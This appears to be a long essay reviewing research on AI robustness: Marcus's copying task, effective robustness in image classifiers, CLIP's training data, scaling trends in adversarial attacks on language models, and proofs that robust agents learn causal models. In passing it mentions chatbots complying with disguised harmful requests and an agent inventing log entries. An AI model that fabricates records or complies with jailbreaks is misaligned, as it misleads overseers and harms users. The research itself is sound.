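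Marcus's network had an extra layer between input and output, and he reports that adding more layers or making them larger doesn't change the behaviour. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Jeff Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) reran the experiment with the numbers 0 to 31. Their simple network had an average squared error of 0.000008 on even numbers and 0.99 on odd ones.

An engineer who noticed the failure could add an odd number, say 0011, to the training set. The simple network will then copy even odd numbers it has never seen, as long as the even numbers stay in the training set. The last input digit is now sometimes 1, so the weights on that digit start to change, and the only weights that fit every example are the ones that copy correctly.

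But the network has learned only about the last place. Suppose the engineers had given it a fifth digit on the left and still trained it only on numbers below 16. The new digit would have been 0 in every example, as the last digit was before, and the network would turn 10101 into 00101. The engineers would need a second patch for that place and another for every place they added later, whereas a person who understood that the rule is "copy" would need none. A patch may achieve even less in a network with more layers, because that network has room to treat 0011 as an isolated exception.

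*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) found that many computer models of learning failed to pick up rules based on sameness unless they saw nearly all the possible inputs. If the task is to copy five binary digits, there are only 32 possible inputs, so engineers could keep patching a network until it copied every one correctly. The network would then be perfectly reliable at its task, but it would have no more of a concept of copying than a printed list of the 32 answers.

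### Marcus's order of events

Marcus describes robust AI as less ambitious than AGI but as an important "step along the way". He disagrees with Kohli about what has to come before it. He sees "no hope" of robust intelligence until researchers build systems with what he and Ernest Davis call deep understanding. Such a system could look at any scenario and answer the questions a journalist would ask about it, such as who did what, and why. It would need abstract knowledge and an internal model of the world that it updates as things happen.

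This is close to the strongest version of Kohli's case, that a system needs the relevant concepts to be dependable on open-ended tasks. Kohli and Marcus could both accept that. Kohli thought pursuing robustness was a good way to find out what was missing, but Marcus thought he already knew. He thought improving existing networks with more data and computing power had some value but wouldn't supply what was missing.

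In 2020 Marcus illustrated the gap with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Given a story in which someone leaves clothes at the dry cleaner's and has not yet collected them, it placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Given six frogs on a log, of which two leave before three more join, it gave the total as seventeen. Later models handle such questions easily. Marcus had predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Its successors don't, so either they work without such models or they formed some during training. Marcus could accept the second possibility, but it would mean that nobody had to build the models in by hand.

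Some evidence supports this case. Marcus holds that reliable abstraction requires symbols, by which he means variables that can stand for anything, as $x$ does in algebra. A rule like "the output is $x$" covers every value of $x$, including values nobody has tried. In 1999 he and his colleagues showed that seven-month-old infants could recognise the pattern ABB in syllables such as "la ta ta" and extend it to new syllables. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama3-70B, an openly available language model, handles abstract rules, its early layers convert words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to each other. Middle layers continue the pattern using the variables, and later layers turn the result back into words, although nobody designed the model to work this way.

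In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a version of the infants' task to investigate where such machinery comes from. Each network saw one complete sequence that followed either ABA or ABB, then the first two items of another, and had to supply the third. In some runs, each word appeared only as A or only as B during training, which gave the network a shortcut. The researchers then tested these networks with the roles reversed. Networks trained with the shortcut and a vocabulary of 100 words were nearly perfect on ordinary tests but failed when the roles were reversed. With a larger vocabulary, networks handled the reversal even if the shortcut had been available throughout training.

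Li and Webb also replaced a network's internal signal for one rule with the signal for another, and counted how often the answer switched accordingly. Frequent switching suggests that the network is using an abstract rule. With 100 words, the answer switched in 5% of cases when there were two rules to learn and in 95% when there were ten. The network's design mattered much less than the variety of the data, and even plain multilayer networks of the kind Marcus criticised showed the same signs of using abstract rules.

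This counts somewhat against the sceptics, because more varied training on a single kind of task changed how the networks generalised. Data can therefore sometimes improve more than skill. Networks that were robust to the reversal also tended to have learned the abstract rule, as Kohli would expect. But Li and Webb achieved this by making shortcuts less useful in general, rather than by finding the failures and adding them to the training set, as an engineer patching a product might.

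Li and Webb's result doesn't show that Marcus's original network could succeed, because they tested familiar words in unfamiliar roles, whereas the last digit in Marcus's task takes a value that never appeared there in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, plain multilayer networks can't learn to tell apart symbols that were absent from training, however long they are trained. Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them. The paper also proves a positive result for transformers, the design behind today's language models.

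### Robust enough for the job

Another argument is that although robustness to every possible change would require concepts, hardly any customer needs that much robustness. People buy products for particular settings, so a product only has to withstand the changes that are likely in its setting, which may require far less than having a concept.

A single concept can apply to very different things. In an interview with VentureBeat during GPT-3's time, Melanie Mitchell discussed a network trained on labelled photographs of bridges. It could detect new bridges, but it wouldn't connect them with a log laid between two river banks, ants that link their bodies to cross a gap, or the idea of bridging a social divide. Newer systems may well do better on such examples. But commercial software for finding road bridges in aerial photographs has to cope with cloud, shadows, snow and replacement cameras.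 It could do all of that for years, and be well worth its price to users, without being able to connect a bridge with a chain of ants.

According to Chollet's textbook, deep networks can generalise only to "known unknowns", variations that the developers anticipated, such as different camera angles and lighting in photographs of pets. He regards this as a serious limitation, and it is one for general intelligence, but handling anticipated variations is more or less what the customer for the bridge software asked for.

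Engineers can also make a product dependable by giving it less to do. Bar-Hillel recommended this for machine translation in 1960. He said a rough translation is often good enough, and where it isn't, the machine can offer a human editor several renderings to choose from. He warned against having the machine always pick the most likely word, because the result would read smoothly and the reader might not notice the mistakes. Such a partnership could be highly reliable while the editor supplied all the concepts.

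The weak point is the phrase "likely changes". Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detects Covid-19 in chest x-rays. Its images of infected and healthy patients came from different collections, and the model learned to use irrelevant differences between them, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It might still perform reasonably well in practice. Vandenburgh compares this to reading the right time from a stopped clock, where the answer is right only by luck.

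He argues that users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its answers are correct, which requires both a good record and answers that couldn't easily have been wrong. The Covid model fails the second requirement because a technician might easily have positioned the patient differently, even if no technician ever does. Average accuracy can also be misleading for a simpler reason. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

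Vandenburgh's requirement rules out some systems that a careless buyer would accept, and it encourages engineers to build models that use the right features. But a model can meet the requirement without having a concept. An x-ray model that uses the lungs and not the shoulders may still lack any concept of what lungs are for or what it is to be ill.

The argument from expected changes works best when someone can list the changes in advance, as with a depot entrance or an aerial camera. It works much less well for a household robot or a general assistant, because users will keep bringing them situations nobody listed. So the sceptics are probably right about most narrow products, and Kohli's case is strongest for the open-ended systems he mainly had in mind.

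### A narrow method that became general

The usual reply to all this is that methods invented for narrow purposes sometimes turn out to be general. Marcus's own copying task provides an example. Among the networks that Jeff Mitchell and colleagues tried was a convolutional one, which uses a single small set of weights and slides it along the input. Each output digit is then

$$y_i=\sum_{k=-2}^{2} v_k\,x_{i+k},$$

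with the same five weights $v_k$ at every position. The earlier digits in the even numbers teach the network that $v_0$ should be 1 and the others 0. Since the last digit uses the same weights, the network copies it correctly without having seen a single odd number. Its error on odd numbers was about 0.00003. The same design works on numbers of any length, and it can also learn to multiply by powers of two, which in binary only means moving the digits along.

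Jeff Mitchell and colleagues credit this design to a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and others on recognising documents, published the same year as Marcus's copying task. So a technique for the fairly narrow job of reading documents contained a solution to a problem that Marcus had posed as a test of abstract generalisation. The technique also builds a kind of robustness into the network, since the network treats a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears.

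The sceptics can fairly respond that people supplied the insight, because the designers assumed that every position should work alike and the network didn't have to discover it. In a similar experiment, the same team tested a system that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. A contradiction holds in both directions, so swapping the two sentences should not have changed the answers, but accuracy on contradictions fell from 85.9% to 78.1%. They then built a version that was forced to treat both orders alike, and its accuracy fell only from 85.7% to 85.2%. On the full set of ordinary test questions, the two versions were less than a percentage point apart. The change built one property of contradiction into the system, and the researchers had to know about that property first.

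This reply therefore supports a fairly modest connection. Work on a robustness failure can lead researchers to a general method if they ask why the failure happened and change the design to address the cause, but they could also just make the failure go away. In the copying task, Jeff Mitchell and colleagues tried relabelling the digits, so that the network received a 0 wherever the number had a 1 and vice versa. This also produced almost perfect copies of odd numbers, with an error even lower than the convolutional network's. They called it "at best a cheap hack", because it would stop working if more than one digit had stayed fixed in training. The test on odd numbers did not reveal this limitation. They recognised the better method by considering how each would perform on other problems.

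## The view that general progress brings robustness, not the reverse

Jeff Mitchell and colleagues had to work out why the copying network failed before they could fix it properly. People who expect general progress to bring robustness think such diagnosis is rarely worth the effort, because a larger network trained on broader data will probably stop making the mistake anyway.

This view applies a broader argument about AI research to robustness. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, wrote that researchers usually work as though computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their systems to get better results soon. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it end up ahead "by a large margin". If robustness follows the same pattern, general training on a larger scale should overtake methods designed for snow, blur or odd angles.

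### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on unfamiliar photographs too, so higher accuracy under a distribution shift doesn't by itself show that a network has become more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each network's accuracy under the shift with the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary images.

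They took networks trained in the standard way and plotted accuracy on the shifted test against accuracy on the ordinary one. After some stretching of the axes, the points fell close to a straight line. The line gives an expected shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ for any ordinary accuracy $x$, and a network's effective robustness is its distance above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

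In an example with invented numbers, standard networks that recognise 90% of vehicles in ordinary photographs recognise 80% in snow, and those that recognise 80% in ordinary photographs recognise 68% in snow. An engineer retrains one of the 90% networks with a method meant to make it robust, and it then scores 80% in ordinary photographs and 74% in snow. Its effective robustness has risen from 0 to 6 points, because a standard network that scores 80% in ordinary photographs would score only 68% in snow.

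But the network also recognises fewer vehicles in snow than it did before retraining. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" to mean the change in shifted accuracy, which here is −6 points. They think a useful method should improve both measures.

### Ordinary accuracy as a predictor

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. The networks classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that vision researchers have long used to compare systems. Of the networks, 86 had some feature meant to make them robust, and another 30 were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

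Some of the tests altered images artificially, such as by adding blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes. Others, the natural tests, used unmodified pictures. One of these, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs that researchers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles.

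Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new photographs extremely well. On ImageNetV2, the line accounted for nearly all the variation among standard networks. Many of the special methods made networks more robust to artificial changes, but most made little or no difference on natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial alterations.

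This is a problem for Kohli's thesis, which depends on robustness to one set of changes carrying over to others. It doesn't fully refute the thesis, because Taori and colleagues found some exceptions. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network did 22.7 points better than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

More training data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. One network trained on 300 million pictures lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, when its ordinary accuracy predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same pictures did slightly worse than predicted. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably need new algorithms, which is nearly the opposite of what Sutton's argument suggests.

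*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and other kinds of image. Old, simple models, such as nearest-neighbour methods, which label a picture by finding the most similar ones in the training set, fell on the same lines as modern neural networks. Longer training, different settings or more pictures of the same kind moved a model along its line but not off it.

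The paper offers a simplified mathematical explanation. Imagine that the pictures of each of two classes form a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and that a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. A distribution shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres some way in a random direction. Then, very nearly,

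$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy gets about 76% after the shift, and one with 98% gets about 92%.

The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with so many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be irrelevant to the classifier. The movement does matter if someone who knows the classifier picks the direction. So even in this very simple setting, ordinary accuracy predicts how well a system handles random changes but not how well it handles an adversary.

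Ordinary accuracy is a less consistent guide to accuracy after a shift in real-world data. Miller and colleagues also trained networks to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Networks that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, later showed that higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower accuracy after a shift. Errors in the training data and a large number of irrelevant features are enough to cause this. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that the model with the highest ordinary accuracy will also do best on samples from elsewhere.

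Networks that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line when they identified animals in pictures from new wildlife cameras, but stayed on the usual line for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which may help with a camera in a new position but is little use for satellite images, which are all taken from above. If that is right, broad data helps when it happens to include the kind of variation involved in the shift.

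### Why CLIP was robust

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, is the best single piece of evidence that general progress brings robustness. It learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. CLIP lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet networks lost about 12. Years of research on specialized robustness methods had produced no comparable gain.

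CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so it wasn't obvious which difference mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible explanations:

- the size of the training set
- the mix of images in it
- the use of language in training
- the written prompts that tell CLIP which classes to look for
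- the training objective, which rewards the network for matching each image with its own caption

To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with class labels. Both sets of networks fell on roughly the same line, well below CLIP. Networks trained on ImageNet with similar matching objectives also showed little or no effective robustness.

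Changing the prompts altered CLIP's effective robustness, but only in a trivial way. The prompts that seemed to help made CLIP less accurate overall, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set. The size of the training set was also an unlikely explanation, because earlier experiments had found that removing a random part of a training set lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

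The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was its mix of training images. Fang and colleagues trained a network on about 15 million varied Flickr photographs without their captions, and then on rough class labels for about 11% of them. They made these labels by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which needs no language model. The network had similar effective robustness to a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

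So CLIP was robust mainly because it had learned from varied pictures. Language helped indirectly, because it meant nobody had to sort web images into consistent classes before training. This fits Sutton's argument quite well, since a general method that could use a huge amount of data did better than techniques designed for robustness. But it doesn't support the idea that scale is enough, because more pictures of the same kind would not have had this effect.

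### Robust to new things, or familiar with more things

CLIP may have coped with seemingly unfamiliar pictures because it had seen similar ones in training. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, pointed out that ImageNet is the ordinary test for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on the web. When they compared models using several ordinary tests that together covered all the models' training data, CLIP's advantage shrank.

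*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separated web images into natural images and artistic renditions, and trained CLIP models on the natural images alone. These models were much worse at recognising renditions than models trained on equally large samples of mixed images, and the gap persisted at every scale tested. CLIP had seemed to generalise well from photographs to drawings partly because its training data included many drawings.

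On Chollet's scale, recognising a drawing of a bus after training on many drawings of buses is only local generalisation. CLIP's developers used a wider training set, which made familiar some cases that would have been new to an older network. Whether the system has trained on similar drawings needn't concern a user who wants the drawing recognised, but it matters a lot in judging whether the system is closer to general intelligence, because the system might still be as bad as before at handling whatever the wider set lacks.

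Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this view. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested several image-text models on difficult natural images and misleading wording. A version of CLIP designed for robustness scored lower than ordinary CLIP on some of the tests, including ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard, where it scored 34.17%. SigLIP2, a newer general model, was the most robust in nearly every condition. The paper suggests that more diverse or better-targeted training data may be the reason.

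Newer models still fail in simple ways. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examined how small changes in a written query affect which images a model retrieves. Changes in punctuation or capitalization had much larger effects than their meaning warranted. Better designs and training reduced the problem considerably but didn't eliminate it. Taori and colleagues were right that special methods transfer poorly and that varied data helps, but the gains from data have turned out much larger than those they saw in 2020.

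### Which robustness tests track general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) considered safety tests in general. They worried that developers could raise a model's scores on these tests by making it more capable, then present the higher scores as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capability score. For 26 chat models, they arranged the results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that every test counted equally. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the score for model $i$ is

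$$\text{Capability}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were the same, and −100% would mean one was the reverse of the other. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety test with a similar correlation is probably measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation under 40% as low.

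For image networks, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. The robustness tests gave very different results:

| What the test contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Language questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| Language questions with typos, paraphrases and similar changes (two tests) | 65.5% and 45.8% |
| Attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests (three tests) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
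| Natural photographs that an earlier network misread (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Photographs with small adversarial alterations | −41.8% |

ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues had already noticed that networks more accurate than ResNet-50 gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet, so a test that is hard for one model can be fairly ordinary for its successors. Much the same happened with the altered language questions. The original questions already had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, so the alterations had hardly changed what the test measured.

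Ren and colleagues found that scores on fixed tests of this sort correlated more closely with capability than scores on attacks that search for each network's weaknesses afresh. This is possibly because such a search can keep finding new weaknesses as networks improve, but they treat a similar argument as an untested intuition. The −41.8% figure comes from 63 networks that were all adversarially trained. The more accurate of these networks tended to be easier to attack, but this may not hold for image networks in general.

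The difference between fixed and dynamic tests doesn't explain the chatbot results, since one of the chatbot tests used a fixed list of 1,405 human-written prompts. A likelier explanation is that a chatbot that complies with a disguised harmful request has usually understood it but responds wrongly, like the agent that invents entries for the bus depot's log, and greater ability doesn't obviously correct that. With only 26 models, correlations this weak can't establish that more capable chatbots are easier to misuse, but they make it unlikely that capability alone was making them much safer.

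Ren and colleagues conclude from Sutton's essay that if a kind of robustness will improve anyway as models grow, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. They also warn against settling such questions by verbal argument. One example they give of a dubious argument is that robustness must be general capability because better generalisation is "the essence of intelligence".

### Language models and scale

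Comparing models from different companies makes it hard to isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in data and training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, each available in many sizes. They trained the models for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive, then measured how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They excluded questions that a model had got wrong before the attack, so that errors it already made wouldn't count as a lack of robustness.

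Without training aimed at safety, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. On film reviews, one attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model, which has about 8 million adjustable values, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which has about 12 billion. On spam, a more than fiftyfold increase in size over part of the range made the models easier to fool. Even the smallest Pythia model was at least 98% accurate on ordinary spam, so robustness can rise and fall with size even when a task is almost solved by the usual measure.

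The pattern was clearer when the researchers trained the models on attacks. Larger models learned to resist from fewer examples, although each example took more computing power. What they learned also often carried over better to a different kind of attack. At every size in the study, doubling both sides' computing power favoured the attacker. That advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but they are extrapolating from models that are small by current standards.

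Earlier results are just as mixed. More data and larger networks improved adversarial robustness in computer vision, and one study suggested that language models become more robust when they use more computation while answering. But some attacks work better on larger language models, and game-playing systems that could beat any person still lost to simple attacks.

### What the correlations leave open

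The lines and correlations show that more capable systems tend to be more robust to many natural changes, but they don't show that capability is the cause. Varied data could improve both separately, in which case a developer who raised capability in some other way might get no extra robustness.

The definition of effective robustness also favours the view that general progress comes first. If a robustness researcher invents a technique that improves accuracy on ordinary and snowy photographs together, the network moves up the line and its effective robustness stays at zero, so the whole improvement counts as ordinary progress. Something like this has probably happened already, because the standard networks that set the baseline include convolutional networks, which people deliberately designed to have a kind of robustness.

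Fang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by changing one thing at a time. Their experiments are good evidence that varied data causes robustness to natural shifts. But varied data isn't the same as general intelligence, and someone who collects it to make a system dependable is doing robustness work. Fang and colleagues recommend designing datasets as a way to make models more reliable.

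Adversarial robustness is even harder to explain as a by-product of general progress. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger models didn't reliably become robust without training to resist attacks, though they made better use of that training than smaller models did.

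## Whether a robust agent must have a general model of its world

All the evidence so far comes from particular systems. Establishing what robustness requires would take a proof, because however many systems researchers test, someone might still build one that is robust for a completely different reason. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, however its makers designed or trained it. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly, so it predicts what happens when someone changes one of them.

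If the proof applied to the systems engineers build, it would strongly support Kohli's claim that robustness and general learning are one problem. It would also support Marcus's call for internal models.

### Interventions, mixtures and regret

Suppose an agent bets on whether a bus will be late. Let $Y$ be 1 if the bus is late and 0 if not, and let $X$ be 1 if a road on its route is closed and 0 if not. The agent earns 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one.

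The depot's records show that road closures and late buses occur together, but they don't show why. Closures might delay buses, or the city might close roads that late buses have jammed. Either could produce the same records, but the two explanations predict different results from closing a road on purpose.

Closing the road on purpose is an intervention, an outside change to a variable, written $\text{do}(X=1)$. Richens and Everitt mostly use local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples include fixing $X$ at 1, swapping its two values, and moving an object a set distance. This restriction lets them describe shifts without assuming which variables influence which.

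A mixture of interventions picks one intervention at random, with a set probability for each. If intervention $\sigma_i$ has probability $p_i$, the mixture $\sigma^*$ gives

$$P(v\mid\sigma^*)=\sum_i p_i\,P(v\mid\sigma_i)$$

for any outcome $v$. Adding random noise to a measurement, for example, is a mixture of many small movements. With the right probabilities, mixtures can produce any distribution over the variables, so they cover a great many distribution shifts.

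Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for deciding), $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy in the same conditions and $U$ is the payoff, then

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

An agent that wins 82% of its bets where the best policy wins 90% has a regret of 0.08. Richens and Everitt count an agent as robust if its regret stays below some limit under every shift in the set. They assume the agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told about it needs at least the same knowledge.

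### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent decides perfectly under every mixture of local interventions, someone who knows the variables and the payoff rule can work out the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model includes every variable that influences the payoff, directly or through others, and the probabilities that connect them.

Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. If the agent's regret is never more than $\delta$, the observer recovers each probability to within an error of $\gamma(\delta)$. This bound is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. The observer may also miss weak causal links.

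Theorem 3 states the converse, that someone who has the causal model can work out the best decision under all these shifts, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is small and grows in proportion to the error.

Richens and Everitt make two assumptions about the task. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect whatever determines its payoff. Betting on the bus meets this condition, but sending a replacement bus doesn't. The second is that the best policy depends on the environment. If the same bet were always best, we could learn nothing from the agent's bets.

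The theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require such exact coincidences that a randomly chosen environment has zero probability of being one. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that affects the spread of a second variable but not its average, when only the average affects the expected payoff. Changing the first variable would not change the best decision, so the agent could ignore it.

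For a more realistic case, suppose a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that if she can still make good decisions after this and any other such change, she must know roughly how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The same would apply to a medical AI that could replace her.

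### Reading a causal model from bets

Suppose that the bus is late with probability 0.9 when someone closes the road and 0.2 when someone opens it. An observer knows the payoff rule but not these probabilities. The agent bets "late" when the road is closed and "on time" when it is open. From these bets, the observer can infer only that the probability of a late bus is above one half when someone closes the road and below one half when someone opens it.

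The observer can learn more from a mixture. With probability $r$, someone closes the road. Otherwise, someone clears the route so that the bus is certain to be on time, which sets $Y$ to 0. The bus is then late with probability $0.9r$. A perfect agent bets "on time" while this is below one half and changes to "late" when $r$ reaches $5/9$. The observer, who sees only where the bet changes, calculates

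$$P(Y=1\mid\text{do}(X=1))=\frac{0.5}{5/9}=0.9.$$

A similar mixture gives the other probability. With probability $s$, someone opens the road. Otherwise, someone holds the bus at a stop until it is late, which sets $Y$ to 1. The chance of lateness is $0.2s+(1-s)=1-0.8s$, which falls to one half at $s=5/8$. At that point the bet changes from "late" to "on time", so the observer calculates the probability as $1-0.5/(5/8)=0.2$.

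Closing the road gives a probability of 0.9 and opening it gives 0.2, so the road must influence the bus. The observer has learned about this influence, and the exact probabilities, without seeing a bus.

The same reasoning can reach variables further from the payoff. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an explanation on the Alignment Forum, describes the argument as moving from the payoff to its causes, then to their causes. Suppose the observer now leaves the road alone and finds, again from a change of bet, that the bus is late 55% of the time. If the road is closed with probability $x$, then $0.9x+0.2(1-x)=0.55$, so $x$ is 0.5.

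Someone with this information could also bet on whether the road is closed after seeing that the bus is late. The probability is $0.45/0.55$, or about 82%. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how general competence arises from narrow training. An agent trained to do one task under many conditions has to learn a causal model, and that model contains what the agent would need for other tasks in the same environment.

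### Imperfect agents

Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. In the first mixture, the two bets differ in expected payoff by $|1.8r-1|$, and the agent may choose the worse bet whenever this difference is 0.1 or less. The agent can therefore switch bets anywhere from $r=0.50$ to $r=0.61$. If the observer treats the switch point as exact, the estimate of the true 0.9 will fall between 1.0 and 0.82.

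The estimate of the true 0.2 will fall between 0.11 and 0.27. After allowing for the agent's possible mistakes, the observer knows that the chance of lateness is above 0.73 with a closure and below 0.35 without one, so closures must delay buses. But if closures only raised the chance of lateness from 0.55 to 0.60, the observer might not be able to detect the link from an agent with this much regret.

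Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, one of which influenced the other, and the agent chose between two decisions. They calculated the better decision in each case and made the agent choose at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions before any shift, the method found the correct direction of influence in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

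The decisions of even fairly error-prone agents can reveal causal structure, at least in very small environments. The simulation doesn't show that agents learn causal models in training, because the researchers didn't train these agents. They calculated the agents' decisions from the true causal model, then checked how much of that model they could recover from the decisions.

### Robustness to fewer shifts

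The theorems apply to agents that can handle interventions on every relevant variable, in any mixture. Ordinary robustness work covers far fewer interventions. For example, an engineer might train a bus-recognition camera to handle snow, glare and a dirty lens without considering most other things that could change.

Suppose the betting agent copes perfectly with every mixture of closing and opening the road, but nobody ever interferes with the bus directly. If someone closes the road with probability $u$ and otherwise opens it, the best bet changes at $u=3/7$, where $0.9u+0.2(1-u)$ equals one half. An agent that wrongly took the probabilities to be 0.7 and 0.35, instead of 0.9 and 0.2, would change its bet at the same point. It would therefore be perfectly robust to every change in the road even though its model was badly wrong.

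That agent has still learned something, since its bets show that closures make lateness more likely, though not by how much. Richens and Everitt likewise expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. The size of that part depends on the shifts, and it could be very small for a narrow product.

Some kinds of robustness may not require a causal model. If one rule is best in every environment, an agent can learn that rule and be robust without knowing anything about how its environment works. A correct sorting program is robust in this way. A single rule is also enough if the agent can see everything that affects its payoff, as it could if it bet after the bus arrived.

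Recognising a bus in a clear photograph comes close to this situation, since the picture mostly determines the answer. Richens and Everitt count noise and adversarial changes among the shifts they can describe as interventions. But to be robust to these alone, an agent mostly has to keep giving the same answer, and the theorems give no reason to think that this requires a causal model.

Even a perfectly robust agent only needs to model the part of its environment that affects its payoff. The betting agent needn't know anything about trams unless trams delay the bus. An agent could therefore have a complete causal model, in the sense of Theorem 1, and still be a specialist. Calling such a limited model a "world model" is compatible with normal usage, since *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that a world model needn't capture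 every aspect of an environment.

### Containing a model and learning one

The observer recovers a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent may not store its knowledge in that form. It could remember only to change its bets at $5/9$ and $5/8$. Those numbers contain the same information as 0.9 and 0.2, so the agent would satisfy the theorem. A sceptic could fairly compare this agent to the printed list of 32 answers to Marcus's copying task.

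The comparison is weaker in a large environment. With dozens of variables, a list of the right decision under every mixture would be too long to store, while a causal model stores the same information much more compactly. A system with limited memory would probably have to use something like a causal model, though Richens and Everitt don't prove this.

They also don't prove that robustness training will produce such a model, and they say explicitly that an incentive to learn one doesn't make simple rewards sufficient. The training data may not contain the information needed to learn one. For example, a learner with unlimited records of closures and delays could find out exactly how often they occur together but still couldn't tell which causes the other. No amount of training on those records could guarantee robustness to interventions on both, unless the learner made a further assumption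 that happened to be correct.

Building robust systems may therefore require data from changed conditions, because more data from the same conditions can leave the causal structure undetermined. Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CLIP by experiment, although they measured accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, not causal knowledge.

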